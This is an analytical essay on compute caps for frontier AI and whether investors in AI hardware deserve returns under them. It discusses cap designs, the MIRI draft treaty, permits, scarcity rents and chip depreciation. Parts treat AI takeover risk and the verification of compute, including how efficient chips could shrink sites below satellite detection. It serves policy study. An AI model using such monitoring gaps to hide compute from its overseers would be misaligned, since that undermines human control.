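# Should investment in AI infrastructure still be rewarded when compute is capped?

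## What a compute cap limits and what has been invested

Compute is the processing power that developers use to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems. It is measured in chips, arithmetic operations (FLOP, short for floating-point operations) or operations per second (FLOP/s). A compute cap is a binding limit on some part of it. Several groups of researchers have proposed a global cap because they fear that companies will otherwise build AI systems that nobody can control. The cap would target frontier compute, which is used to make AI systems more capable than the best existing ones. The rest is permitted compute, such as running existing models for customers, small training runs and ordinary scientific computing.

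Private companies paid for much of the world's AI hardware expecting a profit. The usual defence of that profit is that nobody would have built the capacity without it. But a cap is meant to prevent further frontier capacity, so it is unclear what paying investors would achieve under one. The answer depends partly on the type of cap, since some stop new building and others only redirect existing hardware to different uses.

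### Why proposals limit compute

AI systems improve through more compute and better algorithms. Chips are easier to control than algorithms, because anyone can copy an algorithm at almost no cost and no inspector can count the copies. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) say in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that limits on training are practical to verify because AI chips are expensive and specialised, and a frontier developer needs thousands of them.

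Few firms can make AI chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes a supply chain in which the Dutch company ASML alone builds the most advanced lithography machines, the Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, and three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. Inspectors at a handful of plants could track every new AI chip, and governments could halt production there if necessary.

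Chips already sold are harder to find. Satellites can identify a data centre that draws more than about 10 megawatts because its cooling plant is unusually large for the building. That is enough power for 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, the usual yardstick in these proposals. The threshold comes from one analysis, whose software found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample but none below. A facility with 100 H100s fits inside a 12-metre container and has no distinctive appearance.

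Better algorithms also weaken a fixed cap over time, unless someone lowers it or restricts algorithmic research. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed to reach a given capability have fallen by a factor of three each year. After two years at that pace, a training run of 10^24 FLOP would reach a capability that takes 9 × 10^24 FLOP today.

### Four kinds of cap

The most familiar kind of compute cap limits the total number of operations in a training run. The total doesn't depend on how fast the operations are done, so a developer with few chips can reach the cap by running them for longer.

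A cap on cluster size limits how many chips may work together, or their combined speed. Under a limit of 10^19 FLOP/s, roughly 10,000 H100s, a training run of 10^27 FLOP would take 10^8 seconds, a little over three years, even if every chip ran at full speed throughout.

Four proposals from 2025 give numerical thresholds for these limits: the agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*, and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah and colleagues. Koopmanschap and Barten collected the thresholds.

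| Proposal | Bans training runs above | Licenses or monitors runs above | Bans clusters above | Licenses or monitors clusters above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | no figure | 16 H100s |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | no figure | no figure | no figure |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^19 FLOP/s | 10^17 FLOP/s |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^20 FLOP/s | 10^18 FLOP/s |

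The thresholds for an outright ban differ by up to a factor of a thousand. By 2025, about 30 models had been trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, starting with OpenAI's GPT-4 in 2023. The two lower limits would therefore ban training runs of a size that developers have already completed many times, while the two higher ones would allow licensed runs larger than GPT-4's.

A third kind of cap limits how many chips may exist or how many factories may make. Both Al Ramiah and colleagues and Scher and colleagues include limits on chip production. This kind of cap affects ordinary business most. The same chip can train a new model or serve customers with an old one, so a limit on production restricts permitted compute as well as frontier compute.

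The fourth kind limits the share of its compute that a company may use to advance AI. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, gives an example in which American companies must use at least 70% of their compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research that they must publish. That leaves at most 5% for making models more capable. Setting the customer share at 100% would turn the rule into a pause.

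In November, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) offered a simpler version, in which research and development that advances capabilities is capped at 15% of a company's compute and independent auditors check each company's figures. In the paper's example of reallocation, a company starts by spending 64% of its compute on such research and 19% on customers. After a reallocation somewhat milder than the 15% cap, research takes 19% and customers 51%. The idle share stays at 7%, so the same share of chips is in use, and more of them earn revenue. Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly build better ones, by about a year. They think that delay is probably too short to prevent an AI takeover.

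If a rule limits the share of a company's compute that can go to frontier work, new investment still buys frontier capacity unless the total is also limited. Under a fifteen per cent limit, for example, a company that doubles its chips may double its frontier compute.

### What the MIRI agreement would halt and what it would leave running

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which holds that building superintelligence (AI far beyond humans at every cognitive task) with present methods would most likely end in catastrophe. Their draft has the lowest thresholds in the table and sets out its provisions article by article. The United States and China would sign first and govern by unanimous consent, and other countries would join later. A technical body would inspect facilities and update the thresholds. The halt could last for decades.

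Under the draft, nobody could train a model with more than 10^24 FLOP, or spend more than 10^23 FLOP on post-training, the further training that refines a finished model. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval, and inspectors would watch them. The draft would also restrict research into more capable general-purpose AI, more efficient AI chips and training across scattered machines, since any of these would undo the limits on hardware. Chip factories would have to accept monitoring or close.

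The agreement would affect owners of existing hardware mostly through its rule on clusters. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the draft, anyone with more than 16 H100s' worth of chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to move them into a monitored facility. If inspectors could not verify what the chips were doing, the facility would have to shut down. This low limit is consistent with the agreement's other thresholds. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second at 16-bit precision, so 16 of them at full speed would reach the monitored threshold in about a week and the prohibited one in about two years.

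Companies could still serve customers with their existing models and chips. Training below 10^22 FLOP would need no approval, and the draft allows for narrow applications such as medical diagnosis and self-driving cars. Scher and colleagues considered the harsher option of dismantling the chips and factories, which would be safer in one respect because a country that broke the agreement might then need a decade or more to rebuild. They chose to leave the hardware in place as a compromise between effectiveness and what governments might accept. They concede that even this version would impose costs on industry and financial markets.

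### Where things stand in late 2026

No global compute cap is in force, but the idea of slowing down has moved from research groups into AI companies. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing automated AI development, which they think the world still lacks, but they did not ask for a cap.

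On 12 September Amodei went further, saying that the industry should slow down so that safety measures could catch up. Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman publicly agreed. President Trump rejected the idea the next day, saying that America must keep its lead over China. He told reporters that "whoever wins with AI wins", according to *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC13 Houston. David Sacks, who co-chairs a White House advisory council on science and technology, told the AI leaders that they could agree among themselves not to build superintelligence. The signatories of the July letter had already doubted that this would work, because competition presses each company and country not to slow down alone. If they are right, only a binding limit would hold.

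Congress has not set a compute cap. In mid-September, Stanciuc (2026) counted three AI bills, none with a timetable for a vote, in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) covers the most sweeping idea, a ban on superintelligence.

Diplomacy has produced talks but no limits. When Trump received the Chinese leader Xi Jinping at the White House on 24 September, the two governments launched a dialogue on AI (ChinaFile, *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit*, 2026) and agreed on a safety channel (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). MIRI's path to adoption includes such a channel as an early step, well before any limit on training. When the two leaders met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump rejected global AI regulation, warning that regulation could hamper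 innovation, while Xi called for safety cooperation and wanted the technology to remain under human control (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026).

The newest steps are voluntary. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reported on 30 November that Anthropic had delayed pre-training, the first and broadest phase of training, for its next model until at least January. The same day, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out principles for legislation. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists five, including outside testing and a speed limit on AI that improves AI. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait before a new frontier model may help improve the next one, and that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days.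 Neither waiting period is a compute cap, because waiting periods don't limit the quantity of compute.

Leicht (2026) complains in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that no one knows what pacing means or how to carry it out, but he still expects governments to try it before long. That is reason enough to decide now what investors should get, while nobody knows exactly who would gain from which rule.

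### What investors have at stake and how a cap could reward them

The world holds about 20.2 million frontier AI chips, according to a count by the research group Epoch AI that Koopmanschap and Barten use. MIRI's price of $500,000 for sixteen H100s comes to about $31,000 a chip, and at that price the whole stock would cost around $630 billion. This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, because the stock mixes chips of different makes and ages. It also leaves out land, buildings, power connections and contracts for unbuilt data centres, so the money that a cap could affect is larger. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the chips to the company that owns them, so a government that wanted to pay or tax the owners could identify who owns most of the chips.

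A reward, in what follows, is any benefit that the rules of a cap give to an investor. It can take several forms:

- A permit gives its holder the right to use a stated amount of capped compute. The holder may or may not be free to sell it. Regulators can auction permits or hand them out in proportion to what each firm already holds, which economists call grandfathering.
- Owners may keep a higher price. If a cap holds the supply of compute below demand, its price rises, and owners collect the difference (a scarcity rent) unless a government taxes it away or controls the price.
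- Compensation is money for a loss, for example to the owner of a facility that inspectors have shut.
- A subsidy covers part of the cost of something the government wants, such as monitoring equipment.
- Under a purchase contract, a government undertakes to buy a product or service. An advance market commitment is a purchase contract for something that does not exist yet: the buyer promises a set price if the product meets a stated specification.

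A cap that makes compute scarce raises its price without anyone deciding to raise it, so a government that does nothing has in effect granted the higher price.

People can defend any of these rewards on several grounds, only one of which concerns incentives. The incentive argument supports a payment if the payment, or the prospect of it, will cause somebody to do something useful that they would not otherwise do. Suppose a company finished a data centre a year before the cap. Paying the company now cannot affect its decision to build, so anyone defending the payment on incentive grounds must name some other effect, such as better upkeep or bolder investment by others. The company might also say that it deserves a return for the risk it took (desert) or that it relied on the law as it stood (legitimate expectation). Its critics might reply that the owners of AI hardware are already rich enough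 (equality). Any of these claims may be sound, and perhaps decisive, even if the payment changes nobody's behaviour. They need separate arguments, and the failure of the incentive argument does not refute them.

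## The incentive argument and the premise a cap removes

The incentive argument for rewarding investment in compute has four steps:

1. Investors build capacity if, and only if, they expect at least a normal return: the least they must expect to earn, after costs and allowing for risk, in order to invest.
2. More capacity benefits society.
3. Society should allow a return that is necessary to obtain such a benefit.
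4. Society should therefore allow the returns that bring forth more capacity.

Philosophers have debated a similar argument about high pay. In 1988 the British government lowered the top rate of income tax from 60% to 40%. Supporters argued that talented people would produce more at the lower rate and that the poorest would end up better off. *Incentives, Inequality, and Community* (Cohen, 1991) restates this defence as a principle about when inequality is justified and a factual claim about how talented people behave. Cohen noted that a similar argument exists for returns to capital but left it aside, so applying his analysis to investment in chips goes beyond what he wrote.

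The phrase "if, and only if" comes from MIT OpenCourseWare's *Justice and the social ethos*, a set of lecture notes on the same debate. Applied to compute, "only if" means that investors stop building when returns are too low, and "if" means that a high enough return leads them to build.

### What fails when a cap binds

Suppose the world has reached a fixed cap on frontier compute, and the cap binds, meaning developers would use more compute if it were allowed. Investors still won't buy chips at a loss, so the "only if" half holds. But the "if" half fails, because raising their return from 10% to 30% can't add frontier compute beyond the cap. The extra money goes to whoever owns the existing chips or permits.

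The claim that more capacity benefits society fails too, at least for a government that supports the cap. Such a government adopted the cap because it expects further frontier compute to do more harm than good, and it can't consistently pay investors to supply what it is trying to prevent. An opponent of the cap may still think more capacity would be good, but that is a reason to raise or abolish the cap. While the cap stands, paying investors more would not add any capacity.

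Under some caps, higher returns still lead to more building. If a cap limits the share of compute that goes to frontier work, higher returns still increase frontier capacity, which is counterproductive for the cap's supporters. If governments set a limit far above what developers want to use, it has no effect until demand reaches it. The original argument may hold in full wherever a cap leaves room for more permitted compute.

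Money can also raise AI capabilities without new chips. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) used a catalogue of past algorithmic innovations to calculate what fraction developers could have made under caps of various sizes. It concluded that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. A company that earns more because of a cap could therefore spend the extra money on better algorithms and get more capability from the hardware it has.

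### One chip and three kinds of earnings

An owner's income from a chip can include money that investors had to expect before they would buy it and money that they could have done without. Take a chip that costs $30,000, lasts five years and is then worth nothing. The buyer wants to earn 10% a year. Leaving power and staff aside, the chip must bring in the same sum A each year, where P is the price, r the required return and n the number of years:

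A = P × r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n) = $30,000 × 0.10 / (1 − 1.10^−5) ≈ $7,900

A rental of $7,900 a year gives the buyer exactly the normal return. Of this, $6,000 pays back the purchase price, and the other $1,900 or so compensates the buyer for waiting and taking a risk. Buyers who expect a lower rental will put their money elsewhere.

Once the buyer has paid the $30,000, it is gone whether or not the chip runs, so renting the chip out at any price above running costs is better than switching it off. Economists call earnings above running costs on an existing asset a quasi-rent. If we ignore running costs, the whole $7,900 is quasi-rent. The buyer had to expect that income to buy the chip, but doesn't need it to keep the chip running.

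Suppose a cap makes compute scarce and the rental rises to $20,000 a year. The $12,100 above the rental that yields a normal return is scarcity rent. A government could tax all of it and the next buyer would still earn 10%, so the tax would not stop anyone replacing the chip when it wears out.

In practice the government would have to estimate the normal return, and its estimate might be too low. A buyer who needs 20% because the market is risky must earn about $10,000 a year. If that buyer also expects the chip to last only three years, the figure rises to about $14,200 and the scarcity rent shrinks to $5,800, so a tax of $12,100 would deter the buyer. People in the industry disagree about how long chips last. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), by a research firm that tracks the chip market, reports that financial analysts criticised cloud companies for assuming that chips last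 six years.

The prices in the example are close to real ones. Spheron's *NVIDIA H100 GPU Price 2026* (2026), from a company that rents out chips, puts the price of a single H100 at $25,000 to $35,000. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports the rate that customers of specialist cloud companies paid in mid-October. At that rate, a chip rented out all year without a break would bring in $24,000. But that income also has to cover servers, buildings, power and staff, which the example leaves out, so it doesn't show that owners now earn a scarcity rent.

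Without a cap, unusually high earnings can encourage companies to add more compute. SemiAnalysis found that the price of a one-year H100 contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, as demand for AI services outgrew supply. For an owner whose contract came up for renewal, the increase was worth about $5,700 a year per chip. The owner had already bought that chip, but the increase gave cloud companies a reason to order more. Their orders pushed prices up further at first, because factories could not keep up.

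Over a longer period, new supply tends to bring prices down. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden surplus. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) assumes that owners of hardware can't keep high returns, because anyone can rent similar chips, and that the lasting profits go to the owners of trained models and brands. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, expect compute and robots to become the bottleneck once AI can do all essential work, and hardware's share of income to rise towards 100%. The two views are compatible, because hardware can take a growing share of all income while each chip earns only a normal return, as long as owners keep adding chips.

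A binding limit on the number of chips prevents new supply from arriving in response to a high price, so the price can stay high for as long as demand does. The high price's only remaining use is to ration compute among the people who want it. But users pay the same $20,000 whether the owner keeps the scarcity rent or the government taxes it away, so rationing is not a reason to let the owner keep it.

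### Windfall or loss

Owners of existing chips may gain or lose from a cap, depending on what it limits. Suppose the chip in the example is a year old, with four years left. Its value is the sum of its future rentals, discounted at 10% a year. In the table, each rental is assumed to last all four years, and the $3,000 is only an illustration of what a less profitable use might pay.

| Situation | Yearly rental | Value of the year-old chip |
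|---|---|---|
| No cap | $7,900 | $25,100 |
| Limit on the number of chips | $20,000 | $63,400 |
| Ban on the most profitable use | $3,000 | $9,500 |

A limit on the stock of chips gives this owner a windfall of about $38,300, while a ban on the chip's main use, such as frontier training, costs the owner about $15,600.

Very tight limits on what each party may hold could cost large owners far more. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* gives the example of a cap that lets each actor own and use five H100s. A company with 10,000 H100s could run only five of them. It would have to sell the rest to buyers who could each hold no more than five, and the price would probably collapse.

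Several proposals would push prices in both directions. The MIRI draft would ban large training runs, which reduces demand for chips, and restrict chip production, which reduces future supply. Chip owners would gain or lose depending on which effect was larger. A cap on the share of compute that goes to research creates no shortage of chips. If every company reallocated its chips as in Larsen and Dean's example, the compute available to customers would more than double, and rental prices would fall unless demand also grew.

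A windfall may not last, even under a fixed stock. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (Song, 2026) models an economy where AI becomes ever more productive. In one version, a fixed stock of compute and other inputs together meet a fixed demand. As technology improves, producers spend less and less on the other inputs, and their payments for compute shrink in proportion, so the rent on compute falls almost to zero. In another version, compute sets a hard ceiling on output, and the rent persists as long as people want more than the ceiling allows. A cap on chips resembles the fixed stock, because better algorithms let the same chips do more. The model therefore suggests that owners will keep their windfall only if demand for AI services keeps up with improvements in the algorithms.

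The scarcity rent may also go to someone other than the chip's owner. A new chip that earns $20,000 a year for five years would be worth about $75,800. If governments limit production, the few companies that make chips could raise their price from $30,000 towards that figure and collect the rent on new chips. If governments instead require a permit for each chip, the permit could be worth as much as $45,800 to whoever receives it.

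AI Futures Project's *Plan A* includes permits of this kind. In this scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, and superintelligence does not arrive until 2040. According to provisions quoted in *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review of the scenario, countries in the 2030s limit the growth of robot and compute production to a factor of four a year. Demand is so strong that permits become "the expensive binding constraint", at around $200,000 for each robot. The reviewer expects an even higher price.

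### Whether to sell permits or give them away

Tradable permits tend to end up with the companies that can earn the most from them, however the government hands them out. Suppose a company that analyses medical scans could earn $20,000 from a permit, and a company that runs a chatbot could earn $12,000. In an auction, the medical company outbids the other. If the government instead gives the permit to the chatbot company for free, that company can earn $12,000 by using it or sell it to the medical company for more, perhaps $16,000. It sells, so the medical company uses the compute in both cases. But an auction raises revenue for the government, while the free permit makes the chatbot company $16,000 richer.

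In *Why cap and trade should and does have appeal to politicians*, Hahn and Stavins call this the independence property. A permit market has it if trading meets the cap at the lowest cost and the outcome does not depend on who held the permits first. They connect it to Ronald Coase's 1960 argument that, under certain conditions, the initial distribution of property rights does not affect efficiency.

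Where the property holds, owners can't defend free permits by arguing that they lead to better use of compute, because an auction does so equally well and also raises money. Growiec and colleagues include state-issued compute permits in their survey of redistributive policies, alongside taxes on capital and compute. Whether governments should redistribute is a question about equality, but here they could do it without discouraging anyone from buying chips, as long as the permit price does not exceed the scarcity rent.

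Market power can prevent trading from correcting a bad first allocation, as Hahn and Stavins point out. A frontier developer with most of the permits might refuse to sell to a rival at any reasonable price, because keeping the rival out is worth more to it than the sale. Few companies train frontier models, so this danger is more serious in a compute market than in a pollution market with many power plants.

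Permits may also be worth more together than apart. A company that needs 1,000 permits for a training run and has bought 900 can't start until it finds the rest, and the remaining sellers can hold out for a high price. Bloomberg's *The AI Boom Needs a Market for Compute Just Like Oil* (2025) recommends combinatorial auctions, in which bidders make offers for whole packages. One bidder might want an uninterrupted stretch of time, while another would accept more hours on slower chips at a slightly lower price. Such an auction could allocate permits well from the start, which is a reason to prefer it to giving permits away and letting companies trade them piecemeal.

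Free permits distort decisions when a company can earn more of them by using more compute. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) proposes tradable allowances for inference (running finished models for users) and would leave training uncapped, the reverse of a frontier cap. In Papernotes' summary of the proposal, each company would receive free allowances in proportion to its output in FLOP, adjusted by an industry energy benchmark and a company-specific factor. Companies would still use less compute than with no scheme, according to the summary. But if running an extra operation now earns a company extra allowances, they offset part of the operation's cost, so the company will run more operations than it would under an auction.

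Governments that regard AI as a matter of security may forbid companies to sell permits to a rival country, which would make the initial division of permits between countries permanent. For robots, the reviewer in *Plan A by AI 2040* expects this division to be the hardest part of the deal to negotiate. A per-person limit would reduce China's lead, while the United States would object to a limit based on existing robot numbers.

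Even a perfect market only moves compute to the buyers who will pay most for it, and their work may not be the safest. A government that wants to favor safer work could require more permits for riskier uses.

### Rawls and Cohen on what is necessary

The best-known philosophical defence of incentives comes from John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Rawls's difference principle permits inequalities that improve the position of the worst-off. If surgeons will work longer hours only for higher pay, and the poorest patients benefit from the extra operations, the principle permits the higher pay. The surgeons need not deserve it, and Rawls thinks their talent is largely a matter of luck.

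Cohen accepts the difference principle but asks what "necessary" means. He imagines a doctor who could earn £40,000 a year in a hospital post, although about £15,000 would cover what the doctor needs to do the job and make up for its special burdens. If the doctor refuses to work for less than £40,000, the other £25,000 is necessary only because the doctor demands it. A lax reading of the principle takes such demands as given and permits the full salary, while a strict reading permits only what would be necessary whatever people chose to demand. Cohen argues that people who sincerely believe in the principle must follow the strict reading in their own working lives.

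Cohen compares talented people who say incentive payments are necessary with a kidnapper who tells parents that their child will not come home unless they pay. The statement is true, but only because the kidnapper makes it true. Leary (2022), in *Incentives, structures and ethos*, describes Cohen's underlying worry that justice is supposed to make up for inequalities that come from luck, while incentive payments let lucky people profit from their talents.

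Rawls's defenders reply that the difference principle applies to the basic structure of society, meaning its main institutions, such as tax and property law. Within fair institutions, people may choose their jobs and bargain over pay as they like. Cohen rejects this limit. According to *The difference principle*, he holds that principles of distributive justice also apply to individual choices.

A related reply is that nobody has to devote a whole life to the worst-off, so the doctor may give some weight to personal interests. Cohen is willing to grant such a prerogative, but he objects that it can't justify whatever salary the market offers, which may be far above or below a reasonable compromise. Defenders also argue that people should be able to check whether others are following a rule of justice, as they can with a tax rate. Nobody can observe the lowest salary a particular doctor would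 have accepted.

Capital differs from talent in a way that helps investors, because even a buyer with no interest in personal gain would need $6,000 a year to recover the price of the $30,000 chip. Cohen's challenge therefore applies to at most the other $1,900, and part of that compensates for real risk, much as the doctor's £15,000 compensates for the burdens of the job. The scarcity rent of $12,100 cannot be defended in this way, because the buyer would have bought the chip without it.

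### Payments for chips that already exist

Followers of Rawls and Cohen could disagree about part of the normal return on a chip that nobody has bought yet. Their disagreement hardly matters for a chip built before the cap. A doctor can threaten to work less, but the owner of a finished data centre can't threaten not to have built it, so a payment for building it fails even the lax test.

Owners still control their chips, and one might threaten to switch them off unless the government lets owners keep the full scarcity rent. In the example, an owner who did so after a tax of $12,100 would lose the remaining $7,900, so nobody who cares only about money would carry out the threat. The threat becomes credible if a ban on the chip's main use pushes the rental below running costs, because the owner then saves money by switching off. Paying to keep such chips on would make sense only if some permitted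 use was worth the cost. A very large owner might also idle some chips to raise the rent on the others, but letting it keep the scarcity rent would strengthen that motive.

An owner could argue instead that the scarcity rent does the poor no harm. Cohen's generous reading of the difference principle allows inequalities that leave the worst-off no worse off, but only if removing the inequality could not benefit them. The rent fails this test because a government could collect the $12,100 and spend it on the worst-off without losing any chips.

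Investors may answer that their return was necessary when they decided to build. This is true of the $7,900, but they were motivated by the expectation of the money, and the chips will still exist if they don't receive it. The remaining objections are that withholding it may affect later investors and, separately, that it would defeat a legitimate expectation. The investors' defence doesn't apply to the $12,100 unless they foresaw the cap and bought chips hoping to profit from it.

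## Investment still needed under a fixed total

Investors can reasonably reply that maintaining a fixed total of compute still takes investment, because chips fail or fall behind newer models and somebody has to buy replacements. If nobody expects to earn anything on the next chip, the stock will shrink and customers will lose the permitted compute they depend on. So some return is necessary even under a cap that rules out growth. The remaining questions are how large that return must be and which purchases require it.

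### The cost of standing still

If compute is capped at 10 million chips that last five years and their ages are evenly spread, 2 million wear out each year. At $30,000 each, replacing them costs $60 billion a year. Investors will spend that only if they expect a normal return, which in the earlier example of a five-year chip required a rental of $7,900 a year. For 10 million chips, that is $79 billion a year, of which $60 billion recovers the purchase price and $19 billion compensates investors for waiting and risk.

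If the cap pushes the rental up to $20,000, users pay $200 billion a year. The need to replace chips justifies $79 billion of that, and the other $121 billion is scarcity rent. That need also doesn't justify paying today's owners simply for owning chips. Whoever buys the next chip must expect a return, and that buyer may be a newcomer.

A cap also makes investors' business riskier. Suppose a buyer sees a one-in-ten chance each year that inspectors will shut the site and leave the chip worthless. The rental needed for an average return of 10% then rises from $7,900 to about $10,500. This increase adds a real cost to replacing chips, though the rental is still far below $20,000. A government could avoid most of the increase by promising to compensate buyers of replacement chips if it later shuts them down.

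The even spread of ages is a simplification. According to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, total capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that pace, roughly 70% of the world's AI computing capacity is less than a year old. If a cap then froze total capacity and every chip lasted exactly five years, less than a tenth of that capacity would wear out in the first three years, about a fifth in the fourth and 70% in the fifth. Real chips' lifespans vary, so replacement would be less concentrated than this, but investors would still have little to replace at first and a great deal later.

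### How long a chip lasts

The five-year life is a guess, and how long chips last has long been disputed. Michael Burry, the investor who predicted the 2008 housing collapse, estimates that big technology companies will understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028 because they overestimate how long their chips will last. Fortune (2025) reported his estimate along with a reply from the research firm Alpine Macro, which thinks such fears are overstated. Chip life matters a good deal to the cost of a cap, as the example of the same 10 million chips shows.

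| Life of a chip | Replacements a year | Yearly cost | Rental that yields 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 3.3 million | $100 billion | $12,100 |
| 5 years | 2 million | $60 billion | $7,900 |
| 6 years | 1.7 million | $50 billion | $6,900 |
| 8 years | 1.25 million | $37.5 billion | $5,600 |

The hardware itself seems to last. *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026) notes that Google's cloud business switched off its last P100 chips nine years after their launch, and Microsoft's retired the V100 after eight, in neither case because the chips had stopped working. The often-quoted failure rate of 9% a year is based on interruptions to a Meta training run on 16,384 H100s, including memory errors, most of which a restart fixes. At the American supercomputing centre NCSA, engineers replaced 0.36% of their A100s a year and 0.82% of their H100s. The H100 figure is based on two broken cards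 in 146 days, so it is weak evidence of how the chips age. According to a blog post by Goedecke, the head of Amazon's cloud business claimed in February 2026 that the company had never retired a server with A100s, which Nvidia began making in 2020.

If failures were the only reason to buy, a rate of 0.82% would mean 82,000 replacements a year, for about $2.5 billion.

Sceptics reply that a chip can work perfectly and still be worth nothing. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* notes that an H100 rented for $2.10 an hour in December 2025, down from a peak above $8, and argues that renters were paying for little more than electricity and upkeep. That evidence is now out of date. By mid-October 2026 customers were paying $2.74, on the measure that EconoTimes reported, even though the chips were older. An executive of CoreWeave, which rents out chips, also told a panel that older models, the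 V100 and A100, still earn strong returns. His remarks are weaker evidence because they appeared in sponsored content in The Information and he was discussing how to raise money for more chips.

Rajgopal (2026) argues in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* that a working chip doesn't prove that the company spread its cost over the right number of years or that the purchase earned enough, though the dispute treats these as one question. He also uses Warren Buffett's idea of maintenance spending, the amount a company must spend to hold its competitive position, which may exceed depreciation. Part of that spending goes to replacing working chips because rivals have faster ones.

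A cap can end the regular replacement of chips with newer models or speed it up, depending on whether chip design is also restricted. The MIRI draft would restrict research into more efficient AI chips, so better models would eventually stop arriving and owners would run their existing chips until they broke. In that case the eight-year row is the best guide, though it may be pessimistic. If chip design stays free and the cap makes each place for a chip valuable, owners have a strong reason to replace their chips with newer ones after three years.

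Regulators don't need to know how long a chip will last if they auction permits. If a chip rents for $20,000 a year, a buyer who expects it to last eight years can pay up to $14,400 a year for a permit to run it and still cover the cost of the chip. A buyer who expects five years can pay up to $12,100. A fixed tax of $14,400 would deter the second buyer.

### What the unit of the cap pays investors to improve

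Investors under a cap put their money into whatever the cap doesn't count. So when a government chooses the unit used to measure compute, it also influences, perhaps without meaning to, which kinds of progress will be profitable.

If the law caps the number of chips, owners gain by making each one more powerful. Suppose the cap is 10 million chips, and in one year owners replace 2 million of them with chips four times as fast. Total compute rises 60%, to the equivalent of 16 million old chips, without breaking the cap. This benefits a hospital that rents compute, but frontier developers can use the faster chips too, which defeats a cap meant to hold frontier compute constant. The MIRI draft avoids this problem by counting in H100-equivalents, so a chip four times as fast uses four times as much of the allowance. Owners can still gain from chips that cost less or last longer, neither of which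 adds to the capped total.

A limit on electricity makes chips that do more work per watt more valuable. Data centres have already faced a similar constraint. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, found that power was the most common constraint on AI growth in 2024 and 2025. Princeton CITP describes how an operator with a fixed supply of electricity compares what each chip earns per kilowatt, and scraps a working H100 once a newer chip earns several times as much on the same supply. A power cap therefore shortens the life of chips and raises the amount that investors must spend on replacements, which makes upkeep appear to cost more than just maintaining existing computing capacity would.

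Princeton CITP cites an index in which Nvidia's Blackwell chips are roughly 25 times as efficient as older ones. If that figure is right, a 10-megawatt site that now holds 10,000 H100s could do the work of 250,000. Rewarding efficiency under a power cap would therefore encourage cheaper and cleaner computing, which is welcome, but it would also make computing easier to hide. A site with the equivalent of 10,000 H100s could draw just 0.4 megawatts, which would make it far too small for satellites to pick out.

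**Operations.** A limit on the operations in a training run rewards anyone who can get more capability from each operation. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, measured how fast developers manage this. They placed 179 models on a single scale of capability, C, and related it to training compute, F:

C = k × log F + b

Here k is the gain from more compute and b is the quality of the algorithms. The estimate of k comes from three families of Meta's LLaMA models, because models within a family share a recipe and differ mainly in compute. It averages 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

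Their estimates range from no improvement to a 50-fold improvement, mostly because the three families give different values of k. Frontier capability was rising by about 0.55 units a year in total, and Ho and colleagues' central estimate is that algorithms alone would add about 0.3 with training compute held constant. On those figures, a limit that froze the size of training runs would still allow more than half of that progress to continue.

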